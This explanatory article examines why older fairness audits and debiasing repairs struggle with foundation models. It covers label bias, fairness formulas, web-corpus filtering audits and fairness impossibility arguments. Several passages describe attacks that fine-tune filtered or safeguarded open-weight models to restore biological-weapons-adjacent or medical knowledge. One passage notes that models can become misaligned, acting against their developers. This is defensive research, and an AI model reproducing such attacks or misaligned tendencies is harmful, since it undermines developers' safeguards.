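# Why traditional evaluation and debiasing methods are hard to apply to large foundation models

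## What did the older methods assume?

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. For most of the field's history, each system did one job, such as scoring loan applications or sorting spam. These *narrow systems* have a known input, a known output and a set of labelled examples, which are past cases with the right answer recorded. Researchers and regulators developed methods for finding and fixing the faults in narrow systems. Those methods are poorly suited to *foundation models*, the large models behind chatbots and image generators, which now do many of the same jobs. A few companies train these models, and many others use them for their own purposes.

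The trouble shows up in three kinds of failure. Bias is an unjustified difference in how a system treats or depicts social groups. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) traces it to historical and structural inequalities of power. A veracity failure is a false statement that a system presents as true. A security failure is a weakness that lets someone make a system act against its owner's or user's intentions.

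### A health-care algorithm, from test to repair

The older methods worked about as well as they ever have in one well-documented case of bias. US health systems run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients by how much care they are likely to need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) analysed one widely used ranking algorithm.

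The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those between the 55th and 97th, their own doctor decided whether to enrol them. The label, the quantity the algorithm had learned to predict, was the patient's total medical spending.

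Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, with race reported by the patients themselves. They also had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target, which outside researchers rarely get. They first compared the scores with later spending and found little difference between the groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. They then compared the same scores with health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients than for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so scores that predicted cost accurately were biased as predictions of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the algorithm as "competently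 predicting the wrong thing", a problem usually called label bias.

To gauge the size of the problem, the researchers ran a simulation that repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient just below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu present this increase as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the figures come from the simulation, not from a retrained algorithm.

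Actual retraining changed the results less. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on a random two-thirds of their data and reported results only for the remaining third. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The loss of accuracy from predicting conditions instead of cost was modest. The highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending rather than 16.5%, but for 14.8% of active chronic conditions rather than 10.5%.

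The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company kept the same data, predictors and training process and changed only the label, to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This result covers one measure on one dataset, and in 2019 the company was still planning to release the improved version. Even so, the repair was straightforward because the fault lay in one column of the data, and the company that owned the algorithm could change that column, retrain, and run the same test again.

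### Equal selection and equal error

Obermeyer and colleagues chose a measure to suit the programme they were studying. Other audits start from a general requirement of *group fairness*: some chosen statistic must be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, set out two common versions. Let $A$ stand for a person's group, $\hat{Y}=1$ for a favourable decision, and $Y$ for the truth, such as whether the person really would repay a loan. Equal selection rates, also known as demographic parity, require

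$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Equal error rates, or equalized odds, require

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The second formula tests whether the groups receive favourable decisions equally often, both among people who deserve one ($y=1$) and among people who don't ($y=0$). An auditor can check the first formula knowing only the decisions and the groups, but checking the second also requires knowing who deserved a favourable decision.

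Suppose an employer scores 100 applicants from each of two groups and selects everyone with 60 points or more. That lets in 40 applicants from group A and 28 from group B. The selection-rate ratio is 0.28 divided by 0.40, or 0.70. Under the "80% rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), as Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, every group's rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, so the employer falls short. Suppose too that 40 applicants in group A and 30 in group B could in fact do the job well. The employer can now repair the result by lowering the threshold for group B alone:

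| Group and threshold | Selected | Ratio to group A | Qualified applicants selected | Unqualified applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 60 points | 40 of 100 | – | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 60 (13%) |
| B, 60 points | 28 of 100 | 0.70 | 21 of 30 (70%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| B, 57 points | 32 of 100 | 0.80 | 24 of 30 (80%) | 8 of 70 (11%) |
| B, 52 points | 40 of 100 | 1.00 | 27 of 30 (90%) | 13 of 70 (19%) |

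A threshold of 57 meets the 80% rule and gives qualified applicants the same chance of selection in both groups. Unqualified applicants' chances still differ slightly between the groups, and Hardt and colleagues show how to remove that difference with partly random thresholds. A threshold of 52 makes the selection rates equal, but a qualified applicant from group B then has a better chance than a qualified applicant from group A. Because the groups differ in how many of their members are qualified, only a selection that ignored qualifications could satisfy both formulas. Someone therefore has to choose between them, which is possible when there is a single, known decision to make.

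The law sometimes prohibits this repair, as Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) note in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, because separate thresholds can give two people with the same score different answers based on their group. In the United States, the 80% rule is also in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC guidelines containing the rule adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil-rights law, and the EEOC has proposed rescinding them. The experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, still advise employers to keep checking their selection rates.

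### Where the repairs go

Moving a threshold is a repair after training. It changes how the model's output is used but not the model itself, so it takes little work and an organisation can apply it to a model whose workings it can't see. A repair before training changes the data, for instance by adding examples of a group that appears too rarely, or by correcting the label, as the makers of the health-care algorithm did. A repair during training changes the goal by adding a penalty for differences between groups, which reduces those differences at the expense of some accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues sort the methods for language models similarly, but add a category for changes to how a trained model generates its output.

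Whichever repair a developer picks, the standard check is to score the finished model on a *held-out test set*, a set of labelled examples kept out of training and used only for scoring. Obermeyer and colleagues set aside a third of their hospital data for this purpose. A good score on held-out cases predicts good performance later, provided that later cases resemble them. A hospital that ranks the same kind of patient every year can reasonably assume that they will.

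The traditional method for fixing security flaws comes from ordinary software. Someone reports a flaw, and an engineer finds the lines of code responsible and rewrites them. After automated tests check that nothing else has broken, the supplier sends every user the corrected version, called a *patch*, which fixes that flaw once installed.

These methods look quite different from one another, but they draw on a common stock of assumptions:

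- The task is fixed. An error in ranking patients for a care programme means something definite, because the score has one use.
- Someone knows the correct answer, or can find it out. The hospital's records showed how ill each patient turned out to be, and a software engineer knows what the program should have done.
- Records show who belongs to which group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the threshold repair, in its original form, takes every person's true group as known.
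- People can inspect the data. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by looking at what the label contained.
- Retraining is affordable, so that a developer can change something, train again and compare.
- One owner controls the data, the model and the release of a new version.

Narrow systems never met all of these conditions perfectly. Most commercial algorithms are proprietary, and the hospitals that relied on the health-care algorithm had not built it. But the older methods could still be applied because a single company controlled the label, the training process and updates.

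### What foundation models change

The term *foundation model* dates from August 2021, when more than a hundred people at and around Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report on a new way of building AI. The report defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples, such as the language models BERT and GPT-3, are now outdated, but the definition is still in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition and also covers models that generate images and video.

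Foundation models have no fixed task because they can be adapted to many. GPT-3 could take on a new task from a written description alone, an ability that Bommasani and colleagues say its developers neither specifically trained for nor anticipated. A tester knows what a wrong decision looks like in a loan-scoring system, but can't know whether a foundation model will end up drafting loan decisions, summarising medical notes or writing bedtime stories. Some researchers doubt that any definition of group fairness can cover all these uses. A missed fault also matters more in a foundation model, because every product that developers adapt from it may inherit the fault.

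In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text, for example by filling in a missing word or guessing the next one. The text itself supplies the answers, so nobody has to label anything, which makes training on such a scale possible. But these answers record only what somebody once wrote, not what is correct, so a model that repeats a common falsehood or stereotype may be predicting its training text very well. The repair that worked for the health-care algorithm, replacing cost with need as the thing to predict, has no obvious counterpart here because there is no single label to replace.

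The older methods also relied on affordable retraining, which the expense of pretraining rules out. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues judged that the vast majority of AI researchers could not train a foundation model themselves. With this in mind, Parraga, More and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research*, reviewed the stages at which bias could be corrected. They found correcting the training data unattractive, since a training set could contain billions of items and changing it could be very expensive and weaken the model's general abilities. They also advised against building fairness into the main training run, because no run can satisfy every definition of fairness and the model will be used in many different settings. They thought the most promising options were training the finished model further and wording its prompts carefully.

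That further training is part of what developers now call *post-training*, the later stages that shape how a pretrained model behaves. People write example answers for the model to imitate, or compare its answers so that training can favour the ones they prefer. Post-training restores some of the old conditions, since its datasets are smaller and a developer can repeat it at far lower cost. But it also weakens the assumption that one organisation controls the whole process, because organisations other than the one that did the pretraining can do it too. Bommasani and colleagues divided the life of a foundation model into data creation, data curation, training, adaptation and deployment, and observed that a different organisation could carry out each stage. A hospital might then see how a model's answers affect its patients, but only the company that pretrained the model, which doesn't see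 those patients, could change the pretraining.

The remaining assumptions, that the data can be inspected and that group membership is recorded, do not hold for pretraining data. This data is thinly vetted: developers gather it mostly by automatic means, software filters it, and no group of people ever reviews the whole. Gallegos and colleagues call it "uncurated Internet-based data", which is a slight overstatement because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, even the most permissive crawl of the internet involves some selection and filtering. Outsiders often can't inspect the data at all. OpenAI did not release the training data for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and researchers who audit public web collections must also rely on software and samples. The hospital's records had a field for race that patients filled in themselves, but a web page has no such field for its author or the people it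 describes, so anyone comparing how the data treat two groups must first guess who belongs to them.

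## Can the training data be checked and cleaned?

Nobody can read all the text used to pretrain a large model, so developers use software to check it. The makers of the leading commercial models publish little about how they do this. Much of what outsiders know comes from open projects such as Dolma, a collection of English text that the Allen Institute for AI released so that other researchers could study pretraining. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) recorded how they built the collection and how much text they removed.

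### How software builds a corpus

Most of Dolma comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages gathered since 2007. The archive appears in periodic snapshots, and the team put 25 of them through these steps:

1. A small classifier guessed the language of every page, and the team kept pages that were probably in English. This removed 61.7% of the data.
2. Software deleted very common paragraphs, most of them page headers and menus. By this point 175.1 terabytes had shrunk to 27.7.
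3. It then removed repeat copies of the same web address, which accounted for 53.2% of the documents, and pages with identical text.
4. Simple rules deleted text that did not look like prose. One of them, which drops any paragraph that doesn't end in punctuation, marked 22.7% of all characters for removal.
5. Two classifiers scored each sentence for hateful and sexual content, and pattern-matching software looked for email addresses, phone numbers and the numerical addresses of computers.
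6. A last pass removed paragraphs that still appeared more than once.

Dolma holds about 2.3 trillion words, including smaller collections of code, scientific papers, books and social-media posts. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 17,000 years to read it all. Soldaini and colleagues accept that full inspection is impossible, and that they therefore cannot fully describe the text's quality or the harm it might do.

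Several of these steps need a cutoff, but there are no labelled answers to help choose it. For the hate and sexual-content classifiers, the team tried a strict setting that removed 29% to 35% of the text and a lenient one that removed 5.5% to 7.3%. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on standard tests, but the team chose the lenient setting because strict filtering would have left the corpus below its target size.

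To compare such options, Soldaini and colleagues trained small models with 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They stopped each run early because finishing one for every decision would have cost too much. This follows the old practice of changing the data, retraining and comparing, but only with small, partly trained models, and the team warns that choices made this way may not suit larger ones.

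### What the filters missed and what they threw away

Filtering can introduce its own bias. C4 is a widely used corpus made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words originally compiled to filter a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version they built without this blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million documents, which were 8% of the total but held 21% of the tokens (words and word fragments) because they were long.

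Much of the removed text was harmless. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. In a small sample the team read, 22% of the documents mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

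The blocklist also removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The team inferred each document's dialect using a model built from tweets and census data. That model may label some informal writing as African American English regardless of who wrote it, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap of nearly seven to one is still large. After all the filtering, only 0.07% of C4's documents were in African American English. Dodge and colleagues advise against blocklists because of this disparity.

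Other audits looked at what the filters had let through. For *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues wrote software to count and search text at scale, and ran it on ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. About half the documents were duplicates in both RedPajama, a text corpus, and LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions. The share was above 60% in The Pile, but its makers had repeated some sources on purpose. Earlier research has linked duplication to less efficient training and to models memorising passages. The software also found personal details, toxic language, questions from the tests used to grade models, and thousands of empty documents. A program can count these faults, but it can't check in the same way whether a sentence is true, and a model trained on an error-free corpus would still produce some false statements.

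Unwanted text is harder to count when it keeps changing. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (August 2026) audited eleven open Chinese corpora in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*. They took a small sample of each corpus, extracted the most frequent character strings, looked them up on the web, and had a language model sort them into ordinary content and "pollution", which covered pornography, gambling, gaming and video spam, and meaningless fragments. Pollution made up 0.50% of these strings in the cleanest corpus and 83.38% in the worst. In Common Crawl's Chinese pages, the share rose from 38.0% in 2025 to 79.5% in 2026.

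These percentages count only strings of three or more Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words are shorter, so the share of polluted pages is probably lower. The differences between corpora are more informative, and they show that cleaning reduces pollution but doesn't eliminate it. The full version of one corpus, ChineseWebText, had 2.35% pollution, and the cleaned version had 0.50%.

The audit also shows why a fixed list of banned words soon fails. Of 106,671 polluted strings, 96% appeared in only one of the eleven corpora, so a list built from one corpus would miss most of the pollution in another. Some polluted strings also combine ordinary words. For example, the Chinese for "Philippines" joined to a phrase meaning "apply for a PhD" names a gambling brand.

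### Removing dangerous knowledge

An audit describes the training data, but finding out whether cleaning the data changes what a model can do requires training a new model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers usually add safeguards in post-training, but a few hundred steps of further training can remove them. The researchers tested whether a model that had never been trained on text about a dangerous subject would be harder to corrupt. As a stand-in for dangerous material, they used facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves.

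Their filter had two stages. A language model first listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and software searched every training document for them. Any document with at least two of the terms went to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples to separate the target material from ordinary biology. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two of the terms and needed no further review, so the classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computation used to train a model.

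The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly general web text, with a final stage richer in scientific and instructional material. The strictest filter removed every document the keyword search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final one. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so any difference between them came from the content of that text.

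It was hard to measure what a model doesn't know, because a model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the material. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version. The team found no loss of ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

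The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Circuit breaking, one of those safeguards, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Further training on harmless Wikipedia text undid it but had no such effect on the filtered models.

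Even so, a filtered model could still use dangerous facts supplied in its prompt, and an attack that combined further training with such a prompt defeated every defence. The 10,000-step attack was also short, taking about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues reply that obtaining the text is harder, since the documents and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. They also caution that their models were small and had not been trained as chatbots, and that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect.

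Filtering also kept knowledge out in later experiments, but the results leave some doubt about how long it stays out. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. The method worked better as models grew, and in the largest model its effect on medical text was equivalent to a 7,000-fold cut in training computation.

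*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how quickly the knowledge returns. They removed the most medical fifth of a corpus and trained a model with about a billion parameters on the rest. An attacker then needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to make the model predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. That is far fewer than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests aren't equivalent. Relearning to predict the wording of medical papers is easier than relearning the answers to expert questions, and medicine overlaps with much of the remaining text. A filter's apparent durability seems to depend heavily on the subject and on what counts as recovery.

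### Toxic text that made a model easier to detoxify

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that leaving some toxic language in the training data can help, although it seems an even more obvious thing to filter than weapons biology. They kept the amount of text from C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse, in proportions from zero to 25%. They trained two models with about a billion parameters on each mixture.

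The team then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The most effective was *steering*, which finds the internal signals that go with toxic text and shifts them while the model writes. To measure toxicity, the team had each model continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen, a set of texts about minority groups, and used an automatic tool to score the continuations from 0 to 100 (most toxic). They also measured *loss*, the model's error in predicting ordinary web text, to see how much each treatment reduced general ability.

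| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
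| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model and lost almost no general ability. Strong steering removed nearly all the toxicity but damaged the 4chan model's predictions far more than the clean model's. The benefit of steering peaked when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, although steered models trained on more 4chan data were still less toxic than the clean one.

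Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on plenty of toxic text forms a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which a developer can then suppress without disturbing much else. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers reading the model's internal signals identified toxic text slightly better when the training data included 4chan.

Li and colleagues go too far when they call their result a definitive answer to whether toxic text should be filtered. They trained their models on 20 to 26 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number in Dolma. They used a single forum to represent all toxic writing and one automatic tool to judge the results. They themselves advise developers to find the right proportion of toxic text by experiment.

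### Knowledge and tendencies

Removing bad text made a model safer in one experiment, while adding it made a model safer in the other. O'Brien and colleagues knew of this conflict and speculated that filtering should work well against knowledge but poorly against tendencies. In their view, a scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it. A tendency, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge and can develop from many kinds of text. Existing evidence allows a limited test of this explanation.

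The two kinds of filtering can be compared most closely by how they combine with later safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to both filtered and unfiltered models, and found that filtering and circuit breaking together gave the best protection overall. Li and colleagues found the reverse for toxicity, where post-training worked better on the model trained on toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues also examined models that another group had trained on data cleaned of harmful content in general. Those models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still elicit harmful answers. These results all fit the explanation.

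Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. Filtering reduced toxicity in the untreated models from 49.5 to 41.4, so it can weaken a tendency. The clean model still scored 41.4 after training only on C4, a corpus that already excluded every page with a blocklisted word. Nobody has yet removed both a body of knowledge and a tendency from the same model and compared the results on the same test. The two experiments differ in model size, subject and measure, and any of these differences could account for part of the contrast. The explanation is plausible, but it is better supported for knowledge than for tendencies.

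Screening for tendencies is also difficult because even harmless or unrelated training data can make a model misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts that researchers have produced misaligned models this way.

A stereotype consists largely of which words appear together across millions of pages, each of which may be unobjectionable on its own. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned particular ethnic groups. Of those near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". They then asked a model whose pretraining data included C4 questions with no right answer, such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. Over many such questions, the model favoured "Jewish" and disfavoured "Arab", the same slant as in the text. Dodge and colleagues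 note that this doesn't prove the text caused the model's bias. If it did, deleting any single document wouldn't fix the problem, because the slant is a property of the whole collection.

A developer could try to choose sources instead of deleting pages. The gap between the two groups was 7.5 percentage points in C4 overall and 4.5 in its *New York Times* articles, and there was no gap in its Al Jazeera articles. Dodge and colleagues thought it would be very hard to balance many biases at once this way.

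Dataset curators report the same problem. Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 of them for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* and concluded that finding and removing every misleading correlation is virtually impossible. Nearly all the curators said that what counts as fair depends on the context. One said that race works differently in a South Asian country than in the United States, so a corpus balanced for one place may be unbalanced for the other. Another had seen quality filters remove African American and Hispanic varieties of English, as the C4 blocklist did. None of these researchers removed biased text and retrained a large model to measure the effect, so the argument that filtering would do little to reduce bias relies on an analogy between bias and toxicity.

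### Why a flaw cannot be deleted with its source

Deleting the documents that caused a flaw from the training corpus does not change a model that has already been trained on them. Training adjusts billions of parameters slightly for each batch of text, which mixes the effects of different documents, so no part of the model corresponds to a single document. Finding the responsible documents is also a research problem. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether training examples can be matched to the harmful outputs they lead to by checking whether both push the parameters in similar directions. The study uses a narrow set of examples that researchers already know to be the cause, whereas the developer of a foundation model would have to search billions of documents.

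The reliable remedy is to remove the documents and retrain the model, much as the makers of the health-care algorithm retrained theirs after correcting its label. Retraining a foundation model is often too expensive. When OpenAI trained GPT-3, a bug in its filter let some test questions into the training data, and the company discovered this only after training had finished. Dodge and colleagues report that OpenAI decided retraining would cost too much and instead estimated how much the leak had affected the scores.

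The computation needed to train a model rises steeply with its size, because it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Li and colleagues could train one of their small models within 12 hours on 16 processors. By the rule above, each model in *Deep Ignorance* needed over a hundred times as much computation, and the leading commercial models are far larger still. The classifier that filtered the data in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the total computation, but a developer who wants to change the filter after training has to train the model again.

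A cheaper option is *unlearning*, further training meant to suppress something the model has learned. It tends to hide knowledge without erasing it. When Glarou and Jaggi applied a common unlearning method to their filtered model in the medical experiment, the attacker needed 150,000 tokens to restore the knowledge, up from 100,000. If the model's weights are public, the developer also can't recall copies people already downloaded, so even a perfect repair would reach only people who installed it.

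More durable methods exist, but they have to begin before or during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi got their best result by regularly training the model, throughout pretraining, to predict the removed medical documents worse. Restoring the knowledge then took about 2.1 million tokens, roughly twenty times as many as with filtering alone. Researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describe a way to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete after training. Both methods require the developer to identify the unwanted subject in advance, which is possible for biological weapons but not for a stereotype nobody has noticed or text an attacker has secretly planted.

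## Can a general-purpose model meet a definition of fairness?

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose large language model (LLM) can't satisfy even one definition of group fairness, because its many uses and users call for different things. This claim is stronger than the observation that such definitions often conflict with one another. If it's right, developers who can't remove the bias from their training data also can't adjust the finished model until it meets a definition of fairness, the way an employer can adjust a hiring system by moving a threshold.

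### One model, three tasks

Suppose a company uses the same model to rank job applicants, write a story about a chief executive and translate a sentence from Turkish.

Researchers devised the older definitions of fairness for tasks like ranking job applicants. The decision is who gets an interview, and the groups are made up of applicants, such as men and women. Equal treatment can mean equal selection rates or equal error rates, both of which are clear enough to test. Most employers would also want the model to ignore an applicant's sex.

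The story involves no decision about a real person, because the chief executive is fictional, but readers may absorb a stereotype if every executive in a thousand stories is a man. A tester could count the women but would need a target to compare the count with. Anthis and colleagues describe the same problem in image searches for "CEO", where it is an open question whether the results should show men and women equally or match the proportions among chief executives where the user lives. The target also depends on the request. In February 2024, Google's Gemini model produced images of soldiers and politicians of varied race and sex for historical settings in which nearly all soldiers and politicians were white men.

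The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", an example from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), can be translated as "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor", because the Turkish pronoun covers both. The choice is a single word about a particular doctor whose sex the model may not know. Choosing "he" and "she" equally often would represent men and women equally but would be wrong about half the time. Google Translate has shown both versions of such sentences and let the user choose. But if an earlier sentence identifies the doctor as the speaker's mother, only "she" is correct, and a model that ignored sex could get it wrong.

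Ignoring sex would also be a mistake in medicine, where a patient's sex or pregnancy can determine the right treatment. Race raises similar conflicts. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen et al., 2025) points out that a model altered to avoid racist language may no longer be able to find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or living in a home.

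Most bias tests overlook cases in which groups should be treated differently. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 tests and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. They then wrote 16,000 questions, half of which have a correct answer that distinguishes between groups. One question is whether a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to members of a particular religion, which US law allows. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on popular bias tests rarely reached 0.75 on the new questions. Instructions to avoid bias usually made models do worse on these questions. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was.

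Wang and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the problem may be easier to fix than their results suggest. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) attributes such mistakes to a shortcut, in which models default to equal treatment because it is the simpler rule. Having models look for a relevant difference in one step and decide in the next improved results across ten models and four sets of questions.

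### Logical and practical failures

A fairness rule that suits only some tasks is a poor universal rule, but it may still be possible to meet. Some of the definitions that Anthis and colleagues examine lead to contradictions in a general-purpose model, while others are only very hard to satisfy.

One fixed rule generally cannot satisfy group fairness everywhere. Suppose a model recommends every applicant who has a degree. In a town where 40% of men and 40% of women have degrees, the selection rates are equal. In a town where 40% of men and 20% of women have them, women are selected at half the rate of men. Only a rule that ignores the applicants' characteristics, such as selecting everyone or drawing lots, gives equal rates in every possible town. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair across all populations. An employer in one town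 can still meet the definition there.

The *fair representations* definition requires a model's internal representation of a person to keep as much information as possible while removing every trace of the person's group. A single fixed representation can't remove all information about sex for hiring and also keep the information about sex that a doctor needs. A developer could avoid this conflict by altering the representation separately for each task, but Anthis and colleagues consider this infeasible with current methods.

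*Multi-sided fairness* covers the people who use a system, the people it depicts and the producers of its content. When someone asks for coffee shops in San Francisco, a chatbot can divide its recommendations fairly among the shops. When someone asks how coffee is roasted, it can take the answer from several websites without sending them any visitors. This satisfies a demand for equal exposure, since every website gets none, but it leaves all the producers worse off. The definition still makes sense here, but it no longer protects the producers it was meant to protect.

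A model meets *fairness through unawareness* if its input does not explicitly state anyone's group. A lender can delete the column for sex from a table, but cutting such details from ordinary text can change its meaning. Anthis and colleagues imagine a sentence in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, finds a trip to South America easy. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" removes the hint that she went to Brazil and spoke the language. Models can also infer an author's age, location and gender from other clues in the text. *Dubious Debiasing*, an earlier version of Anthis and colleagues' paper, lists unawareness among the definitions that cannot even be applied to LLMs. That is right about the training text but too strong for a single task, since an employer can remove names and pronouns from applications before the model reads them.

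Two other definitions fail in practice because they need information that nobody has for every use. *Individual fairness* requires similar people to get similar results, so that the difference between two people's results is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the people. This needs a measure of similarity, and one that suits job applicants won't suit patients. *Counterfactual fairness* requires that a person would have received the same result if they had belonged to another group. Changing the name on an application isn't enough to test this, because someone of another race might also have had different schooling and a different career. A tester needs a causal model of how such differences arise, which is hard to build for one task and far harder to build for all of them.

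A system can be unfair even if every part of it is fair. Many products pass the output of one model to another, as when a language model rewrites a request for an image generator. Testing each model separately therefore cannot guarantee that the combination is fair, but a tester can still test the combined system directly.

The number of checks is another practical obstacle. Suppose a developer lists 20 uses, 10 countries and 6 sensitive attributes, such as sex and race. That makes 1,200 combinations, or 4,200 if the developer also considers every pair of attributes. Each combination may need its own definition of fairness and its own data.

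### What "No-Free-Fairness" proves

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) proves three theorems about the limits of fairness, but they address a different problem. The theorems apply to learning systems in general, including narrow ones, provided that someone has defined a loss to measure, such as the share of wrong decisions.

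The main theorem concerns a group for which even the best possible rule makes some mistakes. Let $a(h)$ be the average cost of a rule $h$ over everyone, and $a_b(h^*)$ the cost in the hard group under the best rule, $h^*$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the cost for everyone else divided by the cost for the hard group, so that $\varepsilon=1$ means equality. When $\varepsilon$ is 1 or less, the theorem gives

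$$a(h) \ge \varepsilon\, a_b(h^*).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the right-hand side is also multiplied by the share of people outside the hard group.

Suppose the hard group makes up 20% of the population, and the best rule is wrong about 10% of its members and 2% of everyone else. The overall error rate is then 3.6%. No rule can get the hard group's rate below 10%, so the system can equalize error rates only by raising the rate for everyone else from 2% to at least 10%. The overall rate would then also be at least 10%.

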